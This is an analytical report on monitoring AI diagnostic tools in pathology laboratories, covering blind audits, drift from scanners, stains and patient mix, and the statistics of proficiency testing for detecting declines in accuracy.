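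Asking pathologists to record a diagnosis before they see the software's result is a partial remedy. In the trial, this let the hospitals see that the software and the review that followed had changed 21 of the 386 reports, five of them in ways that might have affected treatment. But even a first reading may not be fully independent. One pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area but recorded the case as benign, knowing that the tool's result would follow. The tool flagged the area, and an extra stain helped establish that it was cancer. The pathologist said they would have ordered the stain if they hadn't had the tool.

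A blind audit avoids more of the problem, because the laboratory gives a random sample of finished cases to a pathologist who has seen neither the tool's answer nor the signed report. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends a similar check for software that works alone, with radiologists reading a random selection of the X-rays it reports as normal. The laboratory's sample has to include cases where the tool and the first pathologist agreed, because any tool errors that the pathologist accepted will be among them.

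The audit may need to be fairly large. Suppose the error rate in the invented laboratory's reports rose from 1% to 5%. If the laboratory re-read 20 cases a month, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a quarter. But it would have about a 45% chance even if the rate had stayed at 1%, so a single error would be weak evidence that the rate had risen.

Before launch, a laboratory can also run the tool on live cases and measure its disagreement with pathologists, hiding the output from them so that it can't influence their diagnoses. Such trials seem to be rare in pathology. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running them, reports that a review found only one for a tool that analyses H&E slides, conducted by the same team.

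### Monitoring in two clinical laboratories

The Geneva hospital's *H. pylori* tool is a good example of monitoring in routine slide work. Besides the quarterly re-check, the hospital automatically tracks image quality, the tool's scores and the share of slides it classifies as positive. The hospital introduced a trial version in April 2024 and has used the validated version since March 2025. When Janowczyk and colleagues described them, the trial version had processed about 6,000 slide images and the validated version about 1,700.

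Janowczyk and colleagues do not report how many alarms occurred, but live use led to changes before the hospital approved the tool. Pathologists rated their confidence in the trial version at 2.5 out of 3, below the target of 2.7, largely because of false positives. The team added a filter for image flaws, which raised the score only to 2.6. It then retrained the model, partly on image patches that pathologists had marked as wrong during routine work, and the score reached 2.93. These ratings measure pathologists' confidence, so they are weaker evidence than a blind audit would be.

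Janowczyk and colleagues also advise against retraining a validated tool as soon as an alarm sounds, because changing the algorithm could create a new version that needs validating again. The laboratory should first look for a change in staining, scanning or data handling and correct that.

The Mayo Clinic laboratory has published fuller numbers, though its tool doesn't read slides. It analyses flow cytometry, in which an instrument measures markers on individual cells, to find leukaemia that remains after treatment. A technologist reviews every result. From May to November 2024 the laboratory monitored 874 cases in several ways:

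- The program that compares new data with the training data raised 26 alerts. Staff traced 17 to patients with unusually heavy disease and the other nine to other cancers or unusual cells. The laboratory's rule for declaring drift requires at least five samples on one day to deviate in the same direction, and this never happened.
- Technologists found 13 positive cases that the tool alone had missed. Twelve involved cells that differed from typical chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, the disease on which the developers had trained the tool.
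- Senior staff re-analysed 84 randomly chosen negative cases and found one false negative. The laboratory had decided in advance to accept no more than one, which gave it 95% confidence that at least 95% of its negative reports were right.

No alarm in those six months led the laboratory to recalibrate or withdraw the tool. The alerts usefully identified unusual patients, but six months without such an alarm can't show how quickly the system would detect a real decline. The re-analysis also tested the tool and technologist together. That combined result probably matters most to patients, but a careful technologist could mask a decline in the tool's performance.

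### The radiology registry

Radiology has the nearest working precedent for monitoring live cases nationally. In November 2024 the American College of Radiology (2024) launched Assess-AI, a registry that collects imaging AI results along with patient demographics, examination details and information from the radiologist's report. It shows a participating facility how its tools perform in its own practice. According to AHRA, an association for imaging managers, it also compares them with national peers.

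The College also runs a recognition programme, the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI), which sets out good practice for acquiring, deploying, maintaining and monitoring AI (*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*). Together, the two programmes do for radiology AI some of what accreditation and shared performance data do for laboratories.

In May 2026 the College approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI. The document, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, gives guidance on using, monitoring and governing the tools. The College's data science institute also published the registry's technical framework in the College's journal, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. These publications are a useful model for pathology, but they mostly explain how monitoring should work. The case for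 copying the registry would be much stronger with figures on how many failing tools it had caught, and how quickly.

Radiology departments vary widely in how much they monitor AI. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019 and has recently increased its monitoring of them (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*). Ten of the participants interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* were not monitoring AI, because many of their projects were still at an early stage.

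Copying the registry might also be harder in pathology. A chest X-ray usually has one report, while a prostate biopsy may involve a dozen or more slides and extra stains but a single diagnosis for the whole case. A pathology registry would need an agreed way to match the tool's answer for each slide with that diagnosis.

### Missing answers and rare diagnoses

All these counts require a reference standard, which is available within days for a cancer detector but late or never for some predictive and prognostic tools. For some prostate biopsies, surgery can give a better reference than the signed report. But usually only men with known cancer have surgery, so it reveals little about cancers that both the tool and the pathologist missed.

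Without reference answers, monitoring results can have more than one explanation. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated the monitoring of two chest X-ray products at two British hospital trusts. At one trust, the readers' estimated agreement with the software rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. The readers may have become too trusting, or they may have learned when the software was reliable, and Luis and colleagues say their data can't distinguish the two.

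Rare conditions are hard to monitor even when the reference diagnoses are reliable. If one biopsy in 500 contains a particular cancer variant, a laboratory that examines 5,000 biopsies a year would see about ten cases. An audit of 20 random biopsies a month would have less than a 40% chance of including any of them in a year. The laboratory could instead review every known case of the variant, but that would leave out any it had failed to recognise. Pooling cases from many laboratories would help if they could agree on how to classify them.

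### False alarms and cost

A chart with a three-standard-deviation limit seldom gives a false alarm, but a laboratory may need many charts to cover different tools, scanners, diagnoses and groups of patients. Thirty charts like the one in the example would produce about one false alarm a year, which seems manageable. Many systems use looser limits, however, which makes false alarms more frequent. Luis and colleagues set each of their charts to have about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study. They found four signals across the two products and acknowledge that some may be due to chance.

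Staff who receive too many alarms may stop responding. Judy Wawira Gichoya told Albert that doctors at Emory largely ignored a tool that warned of bleeding in the brain, because it kept flagging inpatients who had just had surgery, when some bleeding is expected. Yousef and colleagues recommend separate warning and stop thresholds, so that a modest change prompts an investigation and the laboratory suspends the tool only if patients' safety is at risk.

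The cost of monitoring live cases depends mostly on how much staff time it takes. The Mayo laboratory re-analyses 14 negative cases a month. If each took 10.5 minutes, as an analysis did before the tool arrived, this would take about two and a half hours, compared with the roughly 13 hours a month the tool is estimated to save. Checking prostate biopsies can take much more work. In the phase of the English trial where pathologists committed to a diagnosis first, the rules required a second opinion in more than a third of cases. The third hospital gave up after 11 cases because data entry and second opinions took extra time.

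Automated monitoring also needs maintenance. In the chest X-ray study, the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The team tried to extract one trust's data after that, so it could no longer analyse that trust's images or the software's outputs. A laboratory that lost its records this way would struggle to work out when a problem began.

### Combining monitoring with outside tests

Supporters of proficiency testing can reply that even excellent monitoring would not show whether one laboratory is as good as another. A laboratory whose disagreement rate has stayed at 4% for years may have used the tool badly from the start, while one with a rate of 8% may have more careful pathologists or more difficult cases. A national registry can reveal that the two differ, but it can't easily separate the tool's performance from the mix of cases. Proficiency testing avoids this problem because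 both laboratories get the same cases, although the test has to be large enough to detect a decline.

This is an argument for using both methods, and Geneva already does so to some extent. NEQAS, an external scheme, periodically assesses the quality of Geneva's slide cutting, staining and scanning. As of July 2026, the scheme's digital module covered only H&E slides, so it did not cover the immunohistochemistry images that the *H. pylori* tool analyses. *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology* proposes a similar combination, in which each department uses automated drift detection and pathology quality societies collect and share varied test sets.

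Each method could also make the other more useful. If a laboratory did badly on an outside test, its records from live monitoring might show roughly when the decline began and which patients' reports to review. An accreditor could ask to see those records at inspection, including the alarms, how staff responded and the results of blind audits.

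## Why an AI tool's performance changes after it has been validated

If a locked AI tool's performance changes without a vendor update, then the images, the patients, the diagnoses that count as correct, or the way people use the output has changed. A new scanner can shift the tool's scores on every slide. A new source of referrals can increase its false alarms even though the software processes each slide as before.

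Researchers can isolate the effect of a scanner quite well by scanning the same slide on several machines. Changing only the staining, the patients or the diagnostic criteria is much harder, so the evidence on their effects is less direct.

### Scanners and their software

Two scanners that both work at 40× magnification can record different amounts of detail. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one that records a pixel for every 0.25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of tissue and another that records one for every 0.5. *Development of a multi-scanner facility for data acquisition* (Humphries, Kaye and colleagues) describes a British centre with 15 scanners from nine manufacturers, where images of the same slide varied considerably in colour, resolution and contrast. Scans from a single machine can also vary over time. *An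 international study of stain variability in histopathology* (Dunn, Brettle and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that scans from one machine varied by 0.5% within a day but by 8% across days.

A detection tool typically gives each slide image a score and classifies the slide as positive if the score passes a cut-off, such as 0.85. Suppose a new scanner lowers every score by 0.05. The tool still ranks the slides in the same order, so its area under the curve (AUC), which depends only on ranking, stays the same. But a cancerous slide that used to score 0.88 now scores 0.83, and the tool classifies it as negative.

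Changing the scanner can change an AI tool's performance, at least with research models. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 384 breast cancer slides scanned on five machines. The AUC often held steady, but calibration, meaning whether a stated probability of 80% is right about 80% of the time, depended on the scanner. A laboratory that checked only the AUC after buying a scanner could therefore miss a change in calibration.

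An AI model's grades can still agree closely when slides are scanned on different machines. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology*, Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues (2025) scanned 339 prostate biopsy slides from 185 Iraqi patients on three scanners. They compared each model's grades for the same slide using weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A model built specifically for prostate cancer averaged 0.956 across pairs of scanners, and two general-purpose models averaged 0.929 and 0.905. Most grades that changed between scanners moved by only one step. But the main sensitivity and specificity figures come from one scanner, so they don't show whether the number of missed cancers changed between scanners. Staff also rescanned slides by hand when automatic focusing failed, which a busy laboratory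 might not always do.

Two other research models were barely affected by the scanner. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, software that outlines tumours had an average overlap with the reference outline that ranged from 82.9% to 84.6% across five scanners. In *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, a model that predicts a tumour's molecular subtype had an AUC of 0.751 on one scanner and 0.755 on another when tested on 289 cases from Erlangen. But *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found scanner bias when models predicted a lung cancer mutation. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the task, so good results for one tool are little evidence of how another will perform.

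The best evidence on a commercial tool comes from Tolkach, Ovtcharov and colleagues (2023), in *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*. They ran HALO Prostate AI with fixed settings on 5,922 slides from five laboratories and three scanners. Sensitivity ranged from 97.1% to 100% across the test sets, and specificity from 87.5% to 97.6%. Tolkach and colleagues consider this variation clinically acceptable, but it would matter to users, because 1,000 benign slides would produce about 24 false alarms at the highest specificity and 125 at the lowest. The laboratories also differed in staining and patients, so the variation can't be attributed to the scanners alone.

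The tool's design may have helped, because it looks for tumours at 1.5 micrometres per pixel. This is coarser than any of the scanners recorded, so differences in fine detail probably mattered less. Paige Prostate did less well in the small scanner study that the FDA reviewed, where its result for six of 36 benign slides depended on the scan.

A software update can change how a scanner processes colour, compresses images or focuses. None of these experiments changed the scanner's software alone, so they don't show how large the effect is. A laboratory could easily overlook the effect because the scanner is the same one it used for validation.

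### Staining and section thickness

Laboratories stain the same tissue differently, but usually not by much. Dunn and colleagues had 247 laboratories stain sections of cow intestine with their routine H&E stain, then scanned all the slides on one machine. They measured colour on a scale where a difference of up to 2 is visible only on close inspection. About 60% of laboratories were within 2 points of the average, 94% were within 5, and all were within 10.

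Expert assessors passed all 247 slides, and their scores were only weakly related to how dark the stain was. This is reasonable because people tolerate a range of colours, but software may not. Dunn and colleagues measured how much the staining varied, but they did not run an AI tool on the slides to see how much its results would vary.

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, did measure accuracy. They trained seven models to distinguish 14 types of soft tissue tumour, using 835 slides stained by the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in England. They then tested the models on other slides from the hospital and on slides from 74 institutions, all scanned on the same make of scanner. The table gives each model's accuracy, averaged over the 14 types.

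| Model | Hospital's own stain (280 slides) | Stains from 74 institutions (813 slides) |
|---|---|---|
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% |
| ResNet50 (older design) | 82.1% | 46.6% |

Every model did worse on the slides from many institutions, but staining may not explain the entire drop. The two test sets contained different patients, and cases sent to a specialist hospital from elsewhere may be harder. The next step of the experiment gives better evidence for staining. Chai and colleagues added just 121 outside slides to the training set, and accuracy on the outside test set rose significantly for four of the seven models, but not for TITAN, Virchow or PRISM, whose accuracy had dropped the least.

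They also made a set of slides that could have settled the question. They cut sections from a single block of each tumour type, had 30 hospitals stain them, and scanned them on three machines. The colours grouped mostly by scanner, not by hospital, which suggests that the scanner was the larger source of colour variation. But they used these slides to study colour and the models' internal representations, and did not report diagnostic accuracy on them.

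Section thickness has had less attention. According to Dammak and colleagues, laboratories usually cut sections 2 to 5 micrometres thick. Nuclei overlap and lose detail in sections that are too thick, and sections that are too thin may fall apart. A tool that relies on the size or crowding of nuclei could plausibly misread a thick section as more abnormal than it is. The evidence from actual tools is indirect. Tolkach and colleagues noticed poor cutting, poor staining or mechanical damage in some of the cancers that HALO Prostate AI missed, and the FDA's summary for Paige Prostate attributed some false alarms to blur from uneven thickness. Neither evaluation tested the same tissue at several thicknesses.

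Some developers try to remove differences in stain by recolouring every image to a common standard before analysis, but in the endometrial cancer study this lowered one model's average AUC from 0.761 to 0.688 and another's from 0.753 to 0.701. Dunn and colleagues cite several studies in which recolouring improved accuracy, so a laboratory would need to test it with its own tool.

### One model on 17 years of slides

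The closest thing to following a tool over time is a retrospective Swedish study, *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026). It tested one fixed research model on 10,366 biopsy cores collected in 14 regions between 1998 and 2015. Over those years, laboratories changed their methods and the older slides had time to fade.

The model performed about as well on old slides as on new ones. Its agreement with the reference pathologist on grade was 0.83 for the oldest slides and 0.87 for the newest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Limiting the comparison to Malmö, which removes most of the variation between regions, gave 0.88, 0.90 and 0.86 in three successive periods. Two general-purpose models that the team had adapted to the same task did about as well on recent slides but progressively worse on older ones.

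This is encouraging evidence that a well-trained tool can withstand years of ordinary change in a laboratory. But the team scanned all the slides on one model of scanner within about two years, so the study doesn't cover changes in scanning. The analysis also averaged results over several years, so it would probably not have shown a month of errors caused by one batch of stain.

### Patients and prevalence

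If cancer becomes more or less common among the slides, a tool's usefulness can change even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If *p* is the share of slides with cancer, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of the tool's alarms that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

In a laboratory where 40% of slides contain cancer, a tool with 95% sensitivity and 94% specificity correctly flags 380 cancers and raises 36 false alarms per 1,000 slides, so about 91% of its alarms are right. If the hospital starts to biopsy many more men at low risk and the share of slides with cancer falls to 10%, the tool correctly flags 95 cancers and raises 54 false alarms. Only about 64% of its alarms are then right, and pathologists might begin to dismiss them. Missed cancers fall from 20 to 5 per 1,000 slides because fewer slides contain cancer.

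Sensitivity can fall if the cancers become harder to find. A tool that catches 99% of large tumours but only 85% of tiny ones would have an overall sensitivity of about 96% when tiny tumours make up a fifth of cancers, and 92% when they make up half. Agreement on grade also depends on how difficult the cases are. The Swedish model's agreement with pathologists averaged 0.62 on cancers that two of them had graded differently, and 0.90 on a random sample of cores. A laboratory that changed the difficulty of its audit cases could easily mistake the effect on its results for a change in the tool.

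Performance does not always drop when a tool is used on different patients. The prostate-specific model in the Iraqi study was trained only on Swedish and Norwegian slides, but it had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 94.5% on the Iraqi slides. Both were within its ranges at ten European sites (90% to 100% and 87% to 97%). The two general-purpose models detected slightly more cancers but had specificities of only 85.4% and 88.4%.

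Muhammad Ali and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that AI must be biased against populations missing from its training data. The result is good evidence against the strong version of that assumption, but it comes from one hospital and one disease. The team also used freshly cut sections and scanned them in Sweden, so the test was easier than using the tool in Erbil would have been. Battiato and colleagues cite other research in which the risk of misdiagnosis by pathology models varied systematically between demographic groups.

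### Revised diagnostic criteria

Pathologists sometimes change the rules for naming or grading a disease. A tool trained under the old rules keeps applying them, so its agreement with signed reports can fall as soon as the laboratory adopts the new rules, even though the slides and software are the same.

The Swedish study controlled for this problem but did not measure it. Grading guidelines had changed between 1998 and 2015, so pathologists regraded all the biopsies by the 2014 international criteria, which the model had also learned. Regrading was the right choice for testing the effect of old slides, but to measure the effect of new criteria, the team would have had to compare the model's answers with both the original and revised grades.

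The results for HALO Prostate AI illustrate how much the definition of a positive slide can affect measured performance. Tolkach and colleagues set aside 75 slide images that pathologists considered suspicious but could not call cancer or benign. The tool flagged 50 of them. Counting all 75 as positive would add 25 misses to the tool's results, while counting them as benign would add 50 false alarms.

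Laboratories and pathologists can apply the same criteria differently, so the standard used in practice can also shift without an official revision. Ji and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 35,258 patients in which more than half of laboratories differed significantly from the national average in how often they gave the lowest grade. In 71% of laboratories, the pathologists differed significantly from one another. Changing the pathologist can therefore alter a tool's apparent performance, much as changing the rules would.

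### Use outside the intended purpose

A validation covers particular specimens, patients and ways of working. Tolkach and colleagues included only first biopsies from men who had not been treated for prostate cancer. Muhammad Ali and colleagues left out surgically removed prostates and tissue shaved away to relieve a blockage. Their results don't show how the tools would perform on those specimens, or on biopsies taken after radiotherapy, which can make benign glands look abnormal.

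PathProfiler, the image-quality program at Oxford, was reliable on the prostate biopsies it was mainly trained on but raised many false alarms on large surgical specimens. A cancer detector could fail in the same way if a laboratory gave it unfamiliar specimens.

People can also change what they use a tool for, as when the Galveston pathologist uses a "second look" tool to set the reading order. Such a change can spread gradually through a department, and people may not think of it as a change to the test.

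### Whether large pretrained models solve the problem

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model that has learned general features of tissue from huge numbers of slides, and then train a smaller component for a specific task. Foundation models reduce the effect of differences between laboratories on a tool's performance, but tests so far show that they don't eliminate it.

The broadest test is PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 20 foundation models and 34 medical centres, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), which introduced PathoROB, found weaknesses in all 20 models. Thiringer and colleagues found that none of their 14 models was reliably robust to differences between scanners, and that using a larger model, more training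 data or a newer release did not guarantee improvement. Models trained on both images and text seemed somewhat more robust but were less accurate on the diagnostic tasks.

How well foundation models compare depends on the model they are tested against. In the soft tissue tumour study, they easily beat the older ResNet50, which was trained on only 835 slides. The prostate-specific model, trained on more than 50,000 slides from several laboratories and scanners, performed more consistently than two foundation models, both across scanners and on old slides. These results suggest that variety in the training slides matters more than the type of model. But the two prostate studies come from overlapping teams that include the model's developers, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

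Further training can make foundation models more robust. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) applied one method to ten models and raised their average score on PathoROB's robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. The index is higher when a model's internal description of an image reflects the tissue more than the hospital it came from. The models' accuracy on other benchmarks also improved.

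*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* tested for remaining scanner sensitivity using 480 tissue samples that another team had scanned on five machines. It gave a model a small patch of tissue from one scanner and had it find the same patch in images from the others. A scanner-sensitive model tends to choose a neighbouring patch from the same scanner, because the shared colours outweigh the small differences in tissue. The test assesses what a model has learned, but a laboratory can't infer from a better score how many fewer cancers its tool will miss after a change of scanner.

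### How much is known about tools in routine use

Most of this evidence comes from research models tested on stored slides. The main exceptions are the studies of HALO Prostate AI and Paige Prostate, which were also retrospective. The HALO Prostate AI study lists Indica Labs, the tool's maker, among its author affiliations. Tolkach and colleagues call for prospective tests in daily practice.

Tolkach and colleagues point out that another commercial prostate algorithm was calibrated to an outside laboratory's staining, scanning and tissue quality before an early validation on that laboratory's slides. Pantanowitz and colleagues reported in 2020 that the algorithm had a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 97.3% on 355 slides, none of which had been used for the calibration. These figures don't show how well it would have performed without local calibration. A laboratory that changes its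 stain a year after installation is closer to that situation.

None of these studies followed a commercial slide-reading tool in one laboratory for years and documented a decline that staff had missed. Battiato and colleagues warn that such declines can happen, but they name no deployed tool that has had one. The Mayo Clinic monitored its cell-analysis tool for six months and found no drift. The absence of reported declines is weak reassurance, because a laboratory can publish a decline only after noticing it, and many laboratories do not look. The experiments show convincingly that the causes are real, but not how often they harm patients.

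The speeds in the table below follow from how each change comes about, since few studies have timed the effects.

| Cause | Where it arises | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner | Scanning room | At once, on every slide the machine scans |
| Scanner software or settings | Scanner, often through the maker's update | At once, on every slide after the change |
| Day-to-day scanner variation | Scanner | From one day to the next |
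| Stain | Staining bench | At once with a new batch or protocol; over days or weeks as reagents weaken |
| Section thickness | Cutting bench | From slide to slide; a lasting shift may follow a change of staff or equipment |
| Patient mix or prevalence | Clinics and referral patterns | Usually over months or years; at once if the laboratory takes on a new hospital or screening programme |
| Diagnostic criteria | Professional bodies and the laboratory's own pathologists | On the day the laboratory adopts new rules; gradually if pathologists' habits shift |
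| Use outside the intended purpose | Pathologists and managers | From the first unsuitable case; gradually as new habits spread |

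## Whether a proficiency test would detect a decline

A proficiency test can reveal a change in an AI tool's performance only if the test cases go through the step that changed. Finished image files from an organiser would not reveal a weakened stain, because they skip the laboratory's current staining, as do the stored images that some laboratories re-run themselves. The number of cases largely determines how likely a scheme is to find the faults that its test material can reveal.

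### Image files, stained slides and unstained sections

An organiser could put whole-slide images online for every laboratory to run through its tool. It could instead send slides it has already stained, which each laboratory would scan on its own machine. Or it could send unstained sections, which each laboratory would stain and scan before running the tool.

| Test material | What the test examines | What it leaves out |
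|---|---|---|
| Image files | Software version, settings and file handling; the pathologist, if the test asks for a diagnosis | Fixation, cutting, staining, scanning |
| Stained slides | The same, plus the laboratory's scanner | Fixation, cutting, staining |
| Unstained sections | The same, plus the scanner and the laboratory's stain | Fixation, cutting |

Schemes for human readers already use both image files and local staining. RCPAQAP's *Anatomical Pathology*, from the testing arm of the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia, describes one test of the HER2 gene in which participants interpret virtual images. For immunohistochemistry, participants stain a section and return it, and four committee members each mark it out of five. The organiser could include an AI tool by asking the laboratory to scan the stained section and run the tool before returning the section.

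Unstained sections come closest to ordinary work, but they are hard to supply. Cutting one 4-micrometre section for each of 300 laboratories would take 1.2 millimetres of tissue, but a prostate needle core is only about a millimetre across, and a small tumour might disappear partway through. Surgical specimens are larger, but developers have often tested prostate tools only on biopsies. An organiser that stained the sections itself would face the same shortage. It could circulate a single set of slides, but at two weeks per laboratory, the set would take more than 11 years to reach all 300.

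The digital scheme at UK NEQAS CPT, the British provider, avoids the shortage by having laboratories send in their own slides. Mitchell and other staff explained the scheme in articles reprinted with Pathology in Practice's *From COVID-19 tests to free lessons* (2024). Each laboratory submits an H&E slide and its scanner's image of that slide, with a separate pair for every scanner it uses for diagnosis. Assessors score both against set criteria. The scheme tests laboratories' actual staining and scanning, but it produces no diagnosis to grade, and a laboratory may choose one of its better slides.

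The viewing software in UK NEQAS CPT's first trial, in February 2024, couldn't open all the participants' file types. Participants used scanners from seven manufacturers, image management systems from ten, and eight types of exported file. Converting everything to one format would have been simpler but could have changed the images. An organiser that sent out image files for AI tools would have a similar problem, because a tool may accept files from only one make of scanner. The organiser would probably have to scan every test slide on each supported machine.

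Image files can carry patient data, so British hospitals might need a formal data protection assessment before taking part. Assessors who had spent years at the microscope also needed training on screens. Pathology in Practice reported that by December 2024 the team had solved many of these problems and expected to launch the scheme soon. Mitchell wrote that diagnostic AI will need proficiency testing too, but the scheme as described grades images rather than algorithms.

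### One version, one file, one answer

Laboratories that run the same version of a locked program on the same image file with the same settings should all get the same answer, right or wrong, because they are repeating one calculation. In a proficiency test for potassium, by contrast, each laboratory measures the same blood sample with its own instrument, reagents and staff, so results from 300 laboratories come from 300 separate test systems.

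Correlated errors between laboratories greatly reduce what the organiser learns about the tool. If *m* laboratories return *N* answers in total, and their errors on the same slide have a correlation of *ρ*, those answers provide about as much information as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For example, 300 laboratories that each assess the same five files return 1,500 answers. Even if all 1,500 were correct, they would provide only as much information as five independent answers if the correlation were perfect, or about ten if it were 0.5.

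In practice, a few laboratories might get a different answer. Processors can round numbers slightly differently, which could push a borderline score over the cut-off. A laboratory might also have an old version of the software or the wrong cut-off, or its image system might compress the file. A test with shared files is a good way to find such installation faults, but the organiser could measure the software's accuracy on those files by running it once itself.

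### The precedent in genetic testing

Genetics laboratories divide their work in a similar way. Staff prepare and sequence DNA at the bench, and a chain of programs, called a pipeline, then searches the data for mutations. Karl Voelkerding described how the College of American Pathologists (CAP) came to test both parts in its podcast *Revolutionizing Molecular Pathology*. CAP's first programme for inherited mutations, launched in 2015 and graded from 2016, sent laboratories DNA and asked what they found at up to 200 positions. The test was narrow because the DNA came from a single person and contained few harmful mutations.

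CAP added a second programme that used "in silico", or computer-generated, mutations. Laboratories sequenced DNA that CAP supplied and sent back their data files. CAP's software inserted mutations into each file, and the laboratory ran the altered file through its own pipeline. This let CAP include kinds of mutation that were scarce in real samples or would be present in only some of a tumour's cells, and begin to test laboratories that only analyse data. CAP Today's *3 new NGS Surveys on CAP 2016 PT launchpad* (2015) shows that CAP had planned from early on to return each laboratory's own data in its original format.

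This is better than sending every laboratory the same file, because each laboratory's data keep the peculiarities of its own sequencing. It would be difficult to copy in pathology. CAP can add a mutation by changing a string of letters, and it knows the right answer because it made the change. An artificial tumour would have to match the laboratory's stain and focus, and a tool might react to the edge of the inserted area instead of the cancer. A more modest test could blur or recolour a laboratory's own images by known amounts to find how much they can vary before the tool's answers change, but it would not show whether those answers are right.

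Regulators have accepted computer-generated files mainly as a supplement. The FDA saw them as an additional resource for assessing pipelines, according to Tapestry Networks' *Launching a working group to explore expanded use of in-silico reference files* (2022). Professional bodies including CAP also recommended them for checking a pipeline after a software update. CDC's *Proficiency Testing and Alternative Assessment*, a model procedure for sequencing laboratories, lists "electronic samples" among the possible test materials but limits them to the computing stage. *When tests don’t fit the rules* notes that regulators have accepted such evidence for certain measures, such as whether a test reacts to the wrong organism, but concludes that the whole workflow still needs validation. By analogy, image files could be part of a proficiency test for AI, but a scheme that used only image files would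 go beyond this precedent.

Tapestry Networks' *Molecular Diagnostic Quality Assurance Summit Summary of Themes* (2021) describes a pilot that sent laboratories engineered samples, sequence files and digital images of tissue sections. Some laboratories lacked the expertise to import and manage the large data files, and others had to work around restrictions in their commercial systems. In a survey cited in the summary, 36% of relevant laboratory professionals already used computer-generated files and 46% planned to. Whole-slide images are also very large, so some pathology laboratories could have the same trouble.

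### How many slides a test would need

Under CLIA's usual rule for regulated tests, a laboratory passes if it gets at least four of five samples right, so a laboratory whose tool has become less accurate still has a good chance of passing. If a tool is right on a proportion *a* of slides, its chance of failing such a test is 1 − *a*⁵ − 5(1 − *a*)*a*⁴. This is 2.3% at 95% accuracy. At 85% accuracy, the tool makes three times as many errors, but its chance of failing is only 16.5%, so the laboratory would still pass about five times out of six.

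Sanctions are even less likely, because they generally require two failures within three events. If *f* is the chance of failing one event, the chance of failing at least two of three is 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³, or about 7% for the tool at 85%. At three events a year, the laboratory's first failure would come after two years on average.

A test that reliably detected the decline would have to be much larger. Suppose the organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and accepts a 5% chance of failing a tool that has not changed. The normal approximation gives the number of slides as

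*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

For a fall from 95% to 85%, this is about 44 slides. An exact calculation, which accounts for errors coming in whole numbers, gives 52.

| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Chance of failing a five-slide test | Slides needed (approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 37% | 14 |
| 85% | 16.5% | 44 |
| 90% | 8% | 150 |
| 92% | 5% | 383 |

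These figures are for overall accuracy. Sensitivity, the share of cancers the tool detects, is measured only on slides that contain cancer, so a test in which half the slides were benign would need about 88 slides in total to detect the same fall in sensitivity.

A tool's accuracy can differ greatly between laboratories. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) tested algorithms from an international competition. A representative algorithm had a specificity of 92.9% on slides from the two institutions that had supplied its training data, but 75.2% on slides from the United States. If a tool declined that much in one laboratory, it would fail a test with five benign slides only about 36% of the time.

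An organiser could improve its chance of detecting a decline without sending more slides by combining a year's answers. If it failed any laboratory with three or more errors in the year's 15 slides, it would detect the tool with 85% accuracy about 40% of the time and wrongly fail a sound one less than 4% of the time. However, the laboratory might not learn of the problem until the end of the year.

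A proficiency test could also use the tool's raw scores. Suppose the organiser stains and scans a section, runs the tool on it, and compares the score with the laboratory's score for a neighbouring section. If a new scanner lowers the laboratory's scores by 0.05 on average, and the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, about 16 pairs would be enough to detect the shift with the same error rates. A shift in scores doesn't always cause wrong diagnoses, so it would be a reason to investigate the laboratory rather than fail it.

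### Who decides the right answer

For many tissue diagnoses, the best available reference standard is expert opinion. For the American slides in the prostate competition, two specialists reviewed each case and a third settled disagreements. The specialists were experienced and agreed well (a weighted kappa of 0.907), but some cases still needed the third opinion. The training labels were less reliable. Bulten and colleagues report that several competitors used their software to find biopsies that pathologists seemed to have graded wrongly and to drop or relabel them. An organiser should be wary of doing the same with test cases, because an algorithm would then help set the labels used to score other algorithms.

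Proficiency schemes often remove cases on which participants disagree. At RCPAQAP, a committee reviews any diagnostic case with 20% or more discordant answers and may declare it educational or void. This is fair to participants, who shouldn't fail because the experts chose an ambiguous slide, but it tends to remove borderline cases, where a small shift in a tool's scores is most likely to change its answer.

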